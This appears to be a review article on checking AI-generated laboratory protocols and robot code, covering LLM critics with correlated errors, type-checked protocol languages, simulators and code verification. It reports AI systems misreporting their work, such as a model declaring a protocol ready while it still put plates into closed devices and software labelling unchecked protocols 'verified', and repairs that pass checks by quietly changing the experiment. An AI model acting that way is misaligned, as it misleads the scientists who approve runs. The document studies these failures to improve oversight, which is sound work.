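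The change may be recorded outside the protocol. According to the instructions for ACRA's code (*Verification and Execution of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation* by Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin), the software saves the details of each translation in a "labbook" folder and the XDL files in another. A reviewer who opens only the protocol would not see those details, but a note beside the extraction step, such as "source says 30", would be much harder to overlook.

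### Where a person takes part

People annotated the five procedures for ACRA's database of explanations, supplied the 62 earlier translations, evaluated samples of the output, and repeated the failed synthesis, but none of this work counts as approving a protocol before it runs.

The closest thing to an approval step in the article's main text is an optional question to an expert chemist. ACRA asks it while cleaning the procedure, before any XDL exists, and the chemist answers by explaining a passage of the source. The chemist could answer every question correctly without seeing the wrong reflux temperature or the three extractions. The code's instructions don't describe an approval step either.

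In the group's earlier work, an expert corrected SynthReader's output before compilation. ACRA puts the critic at roughly the same step. Adding a person back would be simple, since the XDL is finished and readable before the robot starts.

### One model judging another

Whether the critic can replace the expert depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the translator. In ACRA, both are GPT-4o with different instructions. Suppose the translator makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 procedures and the critic normally catches 80 per cent of mistakes. Two bad protocols would get through. But if 5 of the 10 mistakes came from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the critic would miss those 5 and one of the others, so 6 would get through.

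Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models that graded other models' answers. The graders tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. As a result, they overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or model family.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

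effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 judges and r = 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.2. A laboratory that ran nine critics would get the equivalent of roughly two independent opinions.

A more obvious remedy is to use a critic from another company. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) does this for biology. One model puts the protocol into a structured form, another validates it, and fixed rules then produce the device commands. The study tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as validators on 30 protocols. A robot completed a Bradford assay, a colour test for protein, on the first attempt when GPT-5 wrote the structured protocol and Claude validated it.

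Models from different companies still share errors, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different providers, so better models may make fewer mistakes but more often make the same ones.

*LabCompiler*, which works with biology protocols, provides more favourable evidence. Li and colleagues used language models to score its output and had experts with three to five years of relevant experience score a share of the same material. The experts' overall scores were within two percentage points of the models'. This supports using a model to compare one system with another, but it is weaker evidence that the model judges individual protocols correctly, which is what a scientist approving a run needs. An expert and a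 model could each reject 10 of 100 translations, giving identical totals, without rejecting any of the same ones.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) did look at individual verdicts, but on translations of ordinary mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged 138 translations faithful, and an expert gave much lower scores to only 3 of them, or about 2 per cent. This is encouraging for the use of two judges from different companies. However, the expert could see the models' scores, which may have made agreement more likely. Chemists' instructions, such as "stir overnight", also leave far more unstated than mathematical statements do.

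The critic's most important task is finding missing steps, which language models may be bad at. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had an F1 score of 69.6 per cent, a measure that combines how many of the gaps it found with how many of its reported gaps were real. Current models may do better, and a synthesis procedure is usually shorter than the texts in that test. But ACRA's critic has a harder comparison to make, because XDL rewords everything, so the critic can't just look for missing sentences.

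A critic is still worth having, because it needs few resources and some of its objections will be right. But a reviewer can't tell from ACRA's results how much less scrutiny a protocol needs when the critic raises no objections. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples first, and a laboratory could do that in an afternoon. It could take 100 XDL protocols that chemists have already checked, delete one step from each, and count how many deletions the critic reports.

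## Rejecting physically impossible steps before a run

ACRA's critic is a language model, so a chemist can't know in advance which mistakes it will notice. But a program can find some mistakes with arithmetic alone. For example, it can add up the volumes and detect that a protocol puts 60 mL of water into a 50 mL flask, without knowing what the experiment is for. Several groups have built such checks into a protocol language or into the software that tests a protocol before the run. A reviewer who trusts these checks can skip the arithmetic and spend that time on the science.

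### Keeping count of a tube

To track volume, a compiler records how much liquid each container holds and updates the figure after every line. A line passes only if:

0 ≤ volume before + volume added − volume removed ≤ capacity

Suppose a protocol uses a tube that holds 2.0 mL:

| Line | Instruction | Volume afterwards | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take an empty 2.0 mL tube | 0 mL | Continues |
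| 2 | Add 1.2 mL of dye | 1.2 mL | Continues |
| 3 | Add 1.0 mL of water | 2.2 mL | Stops, 0.2 mL over capacity |
| 4 | Remove 0.5 mL to measure its colour | 1.7 mL | Never gets here |

Line 3 looks fine by itself because 1.0 mL of water fits in a 2.0 mL tube. CLAIRify's verifier would accept it, since it doesn't track what a vessel holds. The final volume of 1.7 mL would fit too, so a reviewer can only catch the spill by tracking the tube's volume after each step. A person can do this for one tube, but a full plate would need 96 running totals.

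The lower limit in the formula catches the opposite mistake, which is taking out more liquid than the tube contains.

The compiler has to know the volumes in advance, which isn't always possible. In the XDL loop that adds 5 mL of water at a time until the liquid is clear, the total depends on a sensor reading. If the loop had a maximum of ten passes, the compiler could assume the worst case of 50 mL and check that the vessel is big enough.

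The count also gives the expected volume in the tube, and the real volume drifts away from it as liquid evaporates and clings to pipette tips.

### BPL: units, physical forms and containers

*Towards autonomous biology*, a preprint from May 2026, introduced the Biology Protocol Language (BPL). BPL's type system, the part of the language that determines which kinds of value can go where, is built around physical rules. Every quantity has a unit, and every reagent has a declared physical form. The compiler tracks the state of every container and rejects physically impossible operations before the run.

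Units prevent a protocol from adding grams to millilitres, and they let software do the conversions. This could have prevented GPT-5's conversion error at Ginkgo, because the model could have written 500 nL and left the arithmetic to the compiler. But if the model did the conversion itself and wrote 0.0005 µL instead of 0.5 µL, the line would still have a valid unit. The compiler could reject it only if it also checked volumes against the smallest amount the robot can dispense.

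In the XDL for the red cabbage experiment, the lines for the juice and the baking soda had the same layout. If each line had to include the reagent's physical form, the soda would be listed as a powder, and a compiler could reject an instruction to draw it into a pipette.

The preprint also describes BPL-COGEN, which translates written procedures into BPL. It combines the compiler with a 30-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for this task. The two work in a loop like CLAIRify's, but the compiler has far more rules about the physical world than CLAIRify's verifier.

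BPL-COGEN scored 95.1 overall for fidelity to the published protocols in 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*, a journal of detailed laboratory methods. The abstract doesn't define the score, and the number of errors a reviewer should expect depends on the definition. If 95.1 were the percentage of protocols without a mistake, about 15 of the 300 would need correcting. If it were the percentage of steps translated correctly, a 40-step protocol would contain about two wrong steps on average, and if the mistakes occurred at random, about 13 per cent of such protocols would have none.

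In a June press release, Bota Biosciences (2026) called the 95.1 per cent figure "first-pass consistency" and wrote that it rose to 98.6 per cent after two rounds of feedback. The preprint's abstract reports 95.1 per cent for the whole pipeline, which already includes the feedback, and doesn't mention 98.6. The preprint is the better source, so a laboratory considering BPL should treat 95.1 per cent as the score after repairs.

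The team also tested BPL in the laboratory by building a library for producing green fluorescent protein and translating a method from HPLC to UHPLC. Both techniques separate a mixture by pumping it through a packed column, but UHPLC uses finer packing and higher pressure. According to the abstract, a single BPL source gave reproducible results whether run by hand or with the help of a liquid handler.

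The HPLC test is difficult because moving a method to another instrument usually means changing its numbers. Switching from a column 150 mm long and 4.6 mm wide to one 50 mm long and 2.1 mm wide reduces the column volume by a factor of about 14, so a 10 µL injection should shrink to about 0.7 µL. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have to decide whether the different numbers describe the same method.

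BPL's strictness could also create work for the reviewer. Bota Biosciences gives "resuspend in an appropriate volume" as an example of vague wording that BPL should replace. The language requires a definite volume, so the model has to supply one if the paper doesn't. The compiler would accept either 200 µL or 2 mL as long as the tube is large enough, although the second makes the sample ten times more dilute. The protocol then looks more precise than the paper, and a reviewer can't tell which numbers the model supplied unless the software marks them.

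### BioScript: what the liquid is, as well as how much

*BioScript* describes an earlier language that also tracks which chemicals a liquid may contain. Its programs run on small chips that use voltages to move droplets around a grid. The developers expected its users to be biologists with little patience for programming, so they made the protocols read like recipes.

One of its rules is that a protocol can't use the same fluid twice:

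```text
(Invented for illustration)
lemonade = mix lemon_juice with sugar_water for 10s
shandy   = mix lemonade with beer for 10s
iced_tea = mix lemonade with tea for 10s
```

The compiler rejects the third line because all the lemonade went into the shandy. Most programming languages would allow it, since using a stored number doesn't use it up. To make both drinks, the protocol would first have to split the lemonade into two droplets.

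Another rule prevents the protocol from mixing chemicals that react dangerously. Two US government agencies have sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups, and they rate pairs of groups as compatible, incompatible or in need of caution. BioScript uses the groups as its types, so the table of combinations has 2,346 pairs (counting each group with itself) instead of the roughly 48 million needed for individual chemicals.

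A fluid can belong to several groups. When two fluids mix, some of each may remain unreacted, so BioScript treats the mixture as possibly containing the ingredients as well as the products. The compiler checks each of one fluid's groups against each of the other's, which makes six pairs if one fluid belongs to two groups and the other to three. It rejects the step if any pair is unsafe. The compiler works out the groups from the chemicals' names, so the biologist doesn't have to look them up.

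BioScript treats two groups of chemicals as incompatible if even one chemical in the first is incompatible with one in the second, so it will reject some harmless mixtures. A laboratory that saw many false alarms might be tempted to switch the check off.

BioScript rejects a protocol that contains an unsafe mixture anywhere in its text, even in a branch that would never run. It therefore doesn't have to determine whether a run will ever reach a dangerous step, a question that Turing proved no algorithm can answer for programs in general.

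The BioScript team proved that a protocol which passes these checks never gets "stuck", meaning that it never reaches an instruction it can't safely carry out. The proof has two parts:

- *Progress:* a protocol that passes the checks has either finished or can carry out its next instruction.
- *Preservation:* after that instruction, the rest of the protocol still passes the checks.

If the compiler accepts a protocol, its first instruction is safe, and the instructions that remain after it runs still pass the compiler's checks. The second instruction is therefore safe too, and so on to the end of the run. This guarantee is stronger than a high benchmark score because it applies to every protocol the compiler accepts, including those not yet written.

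However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the chip. It assumes that the table of reactions is correct and that the reservoir labelled "water" contains water. The table has no entries for quantity or temperature.

One of the article's example protocols needs a sensor during the run because a compiler can't predict exactly how much liquid a droplet will lose. The protocol copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling the droplet. The heat may evaporate some of the liquid, so the protocol measures the droplet after each cycle and adds preheated solution if too much has evaporated.

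### Linking steps by their reagents

BioScript and the Glasgow group's XDL both use handwritten rules. Writing them takes a lot of expert time, and every new field needs its own. Shi, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, tried to generate both the language and its rules automatically from protocols written for human readers.

The software translates a procedure in three stages. In one example, a scientist divides a mixture between two flasks, heats it, lets it cool to room temperature and adds 20 mL of ice water.

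1. The first stage turns each sentence into an operation with named conditions, such as a temperature of 85 °C and a duration of an hour.
2. The second stage fills in what the text leaves out, so "room temperature" becomes 25 °C. It also follows each reagent from the step that produces it to the step that uses it up.
3. The third stage goes through the steps in order and works out what each one requires of the equipment.

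The second stage keeps a list of available materials. Dividing the mixture removes "mixture" from the list and adds "mixture 1" and "mixture 2". If a later step were to heat "mixture", the software would find nothing with that name. BioScript's rule against using a fluid twice has the same effect, but here the software has to work out the flow of materials from ordinary prose.

The third stage catches problems that appear only when sentences are read together. Shi and colleagues give the example of adding 35 mL of water to a flask and then another 25 mL, which requires a flask that can hold at least 60 mL. In the ice water example, the software also adds a limit that isn't in the procedure. Because the water is colder than the mixture, it must be added at less than 1 mL per minute, which would take more than 20 minutes. The slow addition might be sensible, or it might spoil a step that depends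 on rapid cooling, so a chemist should see the limit before approving the protocol.

In their abstract, Shi and colleagues describe the translator's performance as "at par with that of human experts". In their introduction, they more cautiously say that it approaches the performance of skilled experimenters and is substantially better than that of language models alone. Either result would be impressive for software that writes its own rules. But it is harder for a reviewer to inspect a rule and ask why it is there when a program inferred it from a collection of texts than when a person wrote it.

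### PRISM: a rehearsal in a virtual laboratory

A protocol language can track volumes and reagents fairly easily, but rules for everything a robot arm might hit are much harder to write. *PRISM* instead tests the protocol in a virtual copy of the laboratory. Like ACRA's simulation, PRISM's compares settings with the equipment's limits, but it also moves virtual robots through the run.

A team from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago added joints and solid surfaces to 3D models of their robots, then measured the real room and arranged the virtual robots to match. MADSci, the software that runs the real laboratory, sends the virtual robots the same commands it sends the real ones. If an arm collides with something, reaches for a plate that isn't there, or can't reach a position, the simulation returns an error message in English that the language model can use to correct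 the protocol.

This takes some work to set up, so it makes most sense for experiments that a laboratory repeats often. The *PRISM* article in *Digital Discovery* explicitly targets such experiments.

The main test was PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. The correct protocol had 18 robot actions, which moved a plate between a pipetting robot, a sealer, a heating device, a peeler and a plate reader. Five of the six language models omitted the steps to open the heating device and the plate reader before inserting the plate.

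Claude Opus 4.1's first draft had 16 of the 18 actions and nothing extra. The team graded drafts with the F1 score, which for this one is:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + extra + missing) = 32 ÷ (32 + 0 + 2) = 0.94

A score of 0.94 suggests a nearly perfect protocol, but the arm would have pushed a plate into a closed lid.

GPT-5's first draft passed the simulation. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two attempts, as they fixed both lids after one error message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed three attempts because they fixed only the lid named in the error message. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes in such a short protocol.

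Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, also passed on its third attempt, but its protocol left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the reader measures it. A sealed plate still fits in the reader, so the simulation reported no error. A researcher noticed the missing step and told the model, which added it.

The team also tried switching off the simulation and asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own work. They gave it a plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. The model noticed this and moved the first plate, then noticed that the plate was now blocking another position and moved it again. After a final review, it declared the protocol ready, even though the protocol still put plates into closed devices and some plates faced the wrong way. This was one model and one plan, but it illustrates why a model's approval of its own protocol shouldn't count as a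 physical check.

The team then ran a PCR protocol on the real robots. The DNA was copied as expected in the test wells, the control wells stayed at their starting level, and the readings were consistent with those from the same experiment done by hand. The team also generated a protocol for Cell Painting, which stains the parts of a cell with different dyes, but tested it only in simulation and had an expert review it.

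### BioProAgent: making the model wait for the checks

A checker is useful only if the system runs it. In *BioProAgent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents the same tools, including a program that checks instructions against hardware limits. One agent, ReAct, decides which tool to use next, and it often failed to use the checker.

BioProAgent uses a finite-state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them, to control the order of the language model's work. The stages include drafting the experiment, checking the draft, writing the code and repairing the code. The model writes the text at each stage but doesn't choose which stage comes next.

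The system uses five signals. Three record whether it has the background knowledge, a draft and some code. The other two record whether the scientific and physical checks have passed, failed or not yet run. That makes 2³ × 3², or 72, possible combinations, and a prioritized list of rules covers them. The rule for a failed physical check comes first, so the model has to repair the code before it can do anything else.

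The scientific check is a language model with expert-designed instructions, so, as in ACRA, it can miss the same errors as the writer. The physical check is an ordinary program that compares every operation with a registry of limits for 22 instruments and blocks the whole protocol if any operation violates a limit.

Liu and colleagues scored how well the code obeyed the hardware limits and how often its parameters, such as speeds and volumes, matched a reference answer:

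| System | Obeyed hardware limits | Parameters matched |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models without tools | 97.1–99.6% | 20.5–29.5% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| AutoGPT, another agent | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

The models without tools obeyed the limits best, but a laboratory that chose a system on that measure alone would choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues explain that these models wrote simple, conservative code, which rarely breaks a rule but often isn't the experiment the user wanted. BioProAgent had by far the best balance, although roughly four in ten of its parameters still didn't match.

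Removing the state machine reduced BioProAgent's compliance with the hardware limits from 95.6 to 4.9 per cent, while removing the checks reduced it only to 90.2 per cent. The checks were more valuable when Liu and colleagues put physical errors into the code. The full system corrected 90 per cent of those cases, and the three other agents corrected none.

All of these tests took place in simulation. Liu and colleagues argue that the chance of an unsafe action is close to zero, but only if the registry contains every relevant limit and the system has matched each name to the right device. Someone has to enter custom equipment by hand, so a reviewer should at least confirm that the registry includes the instruments in the protocol.

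### Possible, but the wrong experiment

A physical rule can reject a step without determining how the model should fix it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model sets a centrifuge to 25,000 times gravity, but the rotor's limit is 15,000. BioProAgent lowers the force to 15,000, and the step passes. The particles would then take about 1.7 times as long to settle, so a 30-minute spin should become 50 minutes. The repair shown changes only the force, so a biologist might discard material that hadn't settled yet.

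In another example, the model refers to a reagent called `buffer_x`, which isn't in the registry, and BioProAgent replaces it with `trough_1`. The replacement is correct only if that trough holds the right buffer. The physical check can confirm that the trough exists but not what is in it, so someone who knows the bench has to verify the contents.

The overfull tube has the same problem. The original protocol would have measured a sample that was 55 per cent dye, and a model could make the protocol fit in several ways:

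| Repair | Dye in the measured sample |
|---|---|
| Use a larger tube | 55% |
| Add only 0.8 mL of water | 60% |
| Remove the sample before adding the water | 100% |

The compiler would accept all three repairs, but only the larger tube preserves the experiment. The last repair is especially easy to miss because it swaps two lines without changing any volumes.

In PRISM, a researcher reads the final protocol after the simulation, partly to check that the model hasn't changed the science while fixing a physical error. Having the first draft alongside would make this much easier, since a moved line or a lower speed would stand out.

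A laboratory can also turn each mistake it finds into a new rule, as Ginkgo's team did with their schema. For instance, PRISM's simulation could reject any step that puts a sealed plate in the reader. But some laboratories deliberately read plates through a clear seal, and this rule would reject those steps too.

Other mistakes can pass these checks without any repair. When Li and colleagues changed an incubation from 37 °C to 4 °C, every quantity still had a unit, no tube overflowed and no robot arm collided with anything. A compiler can't simply forbid 4 °C, because another step in the same protocol might need that temperature to preserve a sample overnight.

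## Whether the robot code matches the approved protocol

A biologist might correct an incubation temperature from 4 °C to 37 °C and approve the protocol, but the correction is useless if the software that translates the protocol into robot code drops the incubation. The approval therefore covers the run only if the robot code preserves the protocol's meaning. How far people can rely on the translation depends partly on whether fixed rules or a language model produces it.

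### Fixed rules or a fresh translation

A fixed compiler, such as the Chemputer's, turns the same protocol and hardware graph into the same commands every time. It can have bugs, but they come back under the same conditions, so someone can find them, fix them and test the fix. A language model may translate a step correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If it gets one step in 200 wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a protocol with n steps is:

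1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

For 40 steps, the risk is about 18 per cent, and the laboratory takes it again with each new translation. It can reuse checked code, but only until someone changes a volume or moves a plate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends linking each compiled version to what it did in the laboratory. If a well gives an odd result, someone can then find the exact code responsible.

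*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* makes the most direct comparison. It tests two versions of its system on 30 protocols for ELISA, a test that uses antibodies to detect substances such as proteins. In one version, a rule engine turned GPT-5's structured protocol into device commands. In the other, GPT-5 wrote the commands itself. The rule-based version was more accurate and faster, and nearly all its errors came from the structured protocol, which a person could have read. The errors in GPT-5's own commands mostly involved pipette tips, coordinates and the order of steps.

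However, the scoring favoured the rule engine. The study describes the reference commands as the engine's own output, so a different sequence of commands with the same effect would probably have lost points.

Even good rules add details that the reader hasn't seen. In the study's example, one line about washing a plate four times becomes 34 commands. A two-hour incubation at room temperature becomes four commands: move the plate to the heating plate, set it to 20 °C, wait 7,200 seconds and move the plate back. The approved line doesn't specify 20 °C, and Shi and colleagues' translator would have used 25 °C. But because a rule sets the temperature, a biologist can check the rule once and know what "room temperature" will mean in every later protocol.

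*PRISM* argues that simple rules are often not enough. To seal a plate, for example, a robot has to fetch it from wherever it is, and two machines may require conflicting positions. This argument is reasonable for a laboratory that often rearranges its robots. With a stable layout, rules can handle such movements, as they did in the ELISA team's engine, which moved plates between two work areas.

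In *BioMARS* (2025), a language model writes pseudo-code from a fixed set of robot operations, such as `add_liquid` and `shake`, and a rule-based program checks it. The model can't invent an operation the robot lacks, but it can still choose the wrong one.

### LabCompiler, stage by stage

Li and colleagues scored each stage of their LabCompiler system separately, so their results show where a protocol can lose its meaning. The system repairs the written protocol, converts it into a graph of operations, rewrites the graph in standard actions, assigns those actions to devices or people, and produces the device code.

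| What Li and colleagues tested | Result | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of error in 259 student protocols | 54.4%, or 76.8% with stored experience | Against experts' labels |
| Repairing those errors | 45.8 out of 100, or 55.5 with stored experience | Two language models |
| Keeping operations, details and relations in the graph | 96.4, 96.2 and 94.6 out of 100 | Two language models |
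| Assigning steps to a device or a person | 74.7% | Against experts' assignments |
| Producing device code that passes its checks | 63.3% | Device rules and simulators |
| Keeping the experiment's meaning in that code | 53.8 out of 100 | Two language models |

The two judges were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight biologists also scored 30 per cent of the responses, with two biologists scoring each one, and their average scores were close to the models'. They didn't know which system had produced a response or how the models had scored it. Li and colleagues did not measure laboratory outcomes, so the scores apply only to the texts, graphs and code.

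### Repairs with a record

LabCompiler tries to change as little of the written protocol as possible. It compares each repair with the original and sends the protocol back to the model if the error remains or a correct part has changed. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, it marks the protocol as unresolved and doesn't send it to the robots.

LabCompiler records the problem, the evidence and the correction for every change it accepts. For example, it might record that it changed 4 °C to 37 °C because the next step needs growing cells. In a record like this, a reviewer would probably have noticed ACRA's change from thirty extractions to three.

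LabCompiler is also supposed to leave some missing details for a person to fill in, such as the volume when a protocol calls for "an appropriate amount of buffer" and nothing else in it suggests how much. A protocol written in BPL, by contrast, won't compile without a number for the volume.

The 259 student protocols came from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and contained the teams' own mistakes. LabCompiler identified the right type of error, out of four, in 54.4 per cent of them. It did better after repairing 400 other damaged protocols, comparing its repairs with the correct versions, and storing the resulting lessons.

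LabCompiler was better at recognising errors than at repairing them. The judges gave two points for a full repair, one for a partial repair and none for a failure, so even the better score of 55.5 means LabCompiler fully repaired at most 55.5 per cent of the protocols. The gap was widest for missing steps. In the separate test with planted errors, LabCompiler recognised 93.8 per cent of the deletions but scored only 44.4 for repairing them. A biologist could still use the record to see where to look for errors, but shouldn't assume that LabCompiler has fixed them.

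Every protocol in both tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often LabCompiler changes a protocol that was already correct. LabCompiler also labels repaired protocols "verified", which could mislead a reviewer. Li and colleagues explain in their appendix that the label means only that the protocol passed the software's own screening.

### One instruction, seventeen transfers

A language model turns the repaired protocol into a Semantic Experiment Graph. For each operation, the graph lists the materials, amounts and conditions, the operations that must come before it, and the sentence it came from. A fixed program then converts this graph into a Canonical Action Graph, which uses only 26 standard actions, such as liquid transfer, incubation and plate reading.

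In Li and colleagues' example, the protocol is to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well, and 17 wells are occupied. The semantic graph has one operation with 17 targets, and the canonical graph has 17 transfers of 100 µL. A person would much rather read the semantic graph, but the canonical graph is closer to what a robot needs. Each transfer keeps a reference to the operation it came from. If one transfer were listed as 10 µL, a reviewer could trace it back to the sentence in the protocol and see where the number had changed.

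The graph's scores of about 95 don't rule out serious errors. The judges gave 5 points to a graph without errors, 4 to one with minor faults, and 3 or less to one with a critical fault. A score of 96.4 on the 50 protocols in this test means the graphs lost nine of 250 possible points. That could be nine graphs with minor faults, or four with critical faults and one with a minor fault.

The semantic graph seems to help. When Li and colleagues removed it and had the software produce the standard actions directly from the text, the three scores fell to between 85 and 89. Rewording the protocols made little difference to the full system. From 500 reworded versions of the same protocols, it produced graphs that scored between 95.8 and 98.2 for agreement with the originals.

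### From the graph to device code

LabCompiler next groups actions that one device can carry out in a row, such as adding a liquid and mixing it. If one of the 45 devices in its catalogue can handle the whole group, LabCompiler assigns the group to that device. Otherwise, a person gets written instructions.

A person can also take over some steps whose code fails a check. For example, the plate washer in the catalogue accepts volumes only in multiples of 50 µL, so it would reject a 320 µL wash. Washing the plate by hand takes longer, but it keeps the volume that the biologist approved. Code that rounded the volume to 300 µL would run without an error, even though it no longer matched the approved protocol.

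Programs called adapters translate the standard actions into each device's commands. In the appendix, Li and colleagues list 37 devices with an adapter and a compiler, and eight whose commands the software checks against a fixed set of permitted settings. This suggests that much of the translation follows fixed rules, but they don't report how much of the device code the model writes.

A laboratory would need to know whether the code matches the approved protocol before relying on it. The catalogue contains 89 combinations of a device and an action. If each combination always produced commands in the same way, an engineer could test them individually, then concentrate on how they interact. But if a model writes part of the code, passing those tests once is much weaker evidence about the next run.

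Of the steps that a device should have handled, 63.3 per cent had code that passed the checks. The others went to a person or produced no usable code. These failures take up time, but the laboratory discovers them before the run.

The fidelity score of 53.8 counts those failures as zeros. Dividing it by 0.633 gives roughly 85 for the code that passed, although the true figure may differ somewhat because Li and colleagues averaged the scores by protocol. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5 scored about 92 when it wrote device code directly (46.4 ÷ 0.504), perhaps because it succeeded mainly on easier steps. LabCompiler therefore seems to score higher overall because more of its code runs, and there is no sign that the running code follows the protocol more closely.

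The code that passed matters most to someone who has approved only the graph, because the robot would run it. An average score of 85 could mean that most of this code has small flaws, or that a quarter of it scores 40 and the rest is perfect. The graph would look the same in both cases. The drop from about 95 to 85 is reason enough to want a separate check of the code before the robot starts, although it doesn't measure exactly what the last stage loses, since the two tests used different protocols and criteria.

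### ProtoPilot: the plan first, then the code

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, leave more of the final translation to language models. Their system, ProtoPilot, has a coding agent write the device code using a growing library of "skills", which are reusable instructions for tasks such as confirming missing values, arranging the plates and using a manufacturer's commands.

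When ProtoPilot prepared to build plasmids (small rings of DNA), it asked the user about the sequences, reagents and equipment. It generated the workflow for the robot only after the user confirmed the plan, so that confirmation couldn't rule out mistakes in the code.

Jiang and colleagues therefore put the code through three automatic checks. It has to be valid Python, its parameters have to match the device-level procedure, and the manufacturer's software has to export it without problems such as two items in one position or an impossible volume. ProtoPilot's code passed all three in 96.6 per cent of 294 tasks, so about ten failed. Code from the best general-purpose language model in the main test passed in 35 per cent of tasks. On each of four makes of robot, between 29 and 31 of 34 tasks passed.

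Code that passes the gates does not necessarily follow the protocol. ProtoPilot scored 94.1 for protocol fidelity, behind GPT-5.5 at 98.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 97.9, although code from those two models passed the gates in only 17.7 and 7.5 per cent of tasks respectively. This may be because code sometimes has to depart from the protocol to suit a device, and a reviewer would want to see those departures.

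Unlike Li and colleagues, the ProtoPilot team also ran experiments. In one, they made 16 variants of two light-producing enzymes, and DNA sequencing confirmed 15 of them. This result is good evidence that the right liquids reached the right wells, since swapping two sets of ingredients would have produced variants that didn't match their labels. It is weaker evidence about exact amounts, because a reaction may still work with slightly too little of an ingredient.

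The reported failures didn't come from the translation into code, so they would have happened even if the code had matched the approved protocol perfectly. The DNA for the sixteenth variant failed to copy properly. In a longer DNA assembly experiment, one pair of primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts, also produced unwanted fragments. Later, bacteria grew on a control plate where an antibiotic should have killed them. ProtoPilot attributed the growth to inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates, and the experiment worked with new primers, fresh plates and a smaller volume.

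### What a simulator accepts

Running the code in the manufacturer's simulator takes little effort, and LabCompiler does this where it can. But even tests of a program's behavior can miss faults. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which compares ways of checking programs that control physical equipment, gives an example from industrial control in which sabotaged programs that never finish would have satisfied an obvious safety rule for a valve.

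Finding errors in lab robot code often requires knowledge of the assay. For example, PCR usually includes a control well with no DNA sample. If the robot uses the same pipette tip for a sample and then for the control, it can carry DNA into the control, and nobody can trust the results on that plate. A simulator wouldn't flag this, because the sequence of movements is legal. PRISM's virtual robots wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the simulation doesn't model liquids.

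Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, check Python scripts for the OT-2 robot by giving them to a language model along with 22 rules about particular assays. They tested this on 24 scripts, 13 of which contained a planted error. With the rules, each of five language models found all 13 errors and raised between one and three false alarms. Without the rules, the models still found the errors, but four of the five raised at least six false alarms.

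Each planted error broke one of the rules, so the test shows that the system can find mistakes someone has anticipated. The system also found unplanted errors in two Opentrons tutorial scripts that Setty and colleagues had included as correct examples. Both scripts reused tips in a way that could spoil a dilution series.

Some failures, such as a missing tip or a bubble in the liquid, don't appear in any code. Setty and colleagues added a camera that monitors the pipette during the run. In live tests, it detected a missing tip five times out of five, but when the tip held water, its default settings detected none of five incomplete transfers.

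### Translating the code back

Another remedy is to translate the robot code back into a protocol and compare the result with the approved one. Researchers already use this kind of round trip to check formal descriptions of software, but *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a round trip isn't always a reliable sign of a correct translation. Suppose the protocol calls for two washes and the code contains one. A language model biased toward two washes might write "wash twice" when it translates the code back, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

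The same paper suggests a stricter way to compare the texts. Its method checks whether each clause in either text has a counterpart in the other, instead of asking a model whether the two mean the same thing. For a laboratory protocol, this would mean checking that every operation and amount in either text has a match in the other.

A program could do part of this check without a language model by running the code in a simulator, adding up what each well receives, and comparing the totals with the 17 transfers in LabCompiler's canonical graph. This would catch a missing well or a volume of 10 µL.

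The ELISA team's validator, a second language model, also compares the device commands with the written protocol. When GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick served as validators, they approved translations too readily, so the loop barely improved them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, the translation accuracy of the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

All these comparisons can miss a detail that the protocol never mentioned. This line of code adds the blue dye to 17 wells:

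```python
# Invented for illustration
pipette.transfer(100, dye, plate.wells()[:17], new_tip="once")
```

The robot code translates back to "add 100 µL of dye to each of 17 wells", which matches the approved protocol. But `new_tip="once"` makes the robot use one tip for all 17 wells, and if the tip touches the liquid, it can carry traces of one sample into the next. A person reading the protocol can object to this only if the protocol language can express when the robot changes tips.

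## Steps the languages cannot express and the lack of one standard

A protocol language with a small vocabulary is quick to learn and read, but when a procedure includes a step the language has no word for, the translator has to approximate the step, leave it to a person or drop it. The language's designers could add words for changing pipette tips, adjusting acidity or lifting a flask out of a hot bath, but each addition gives reviewers more to learn.

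### What XDL could not express

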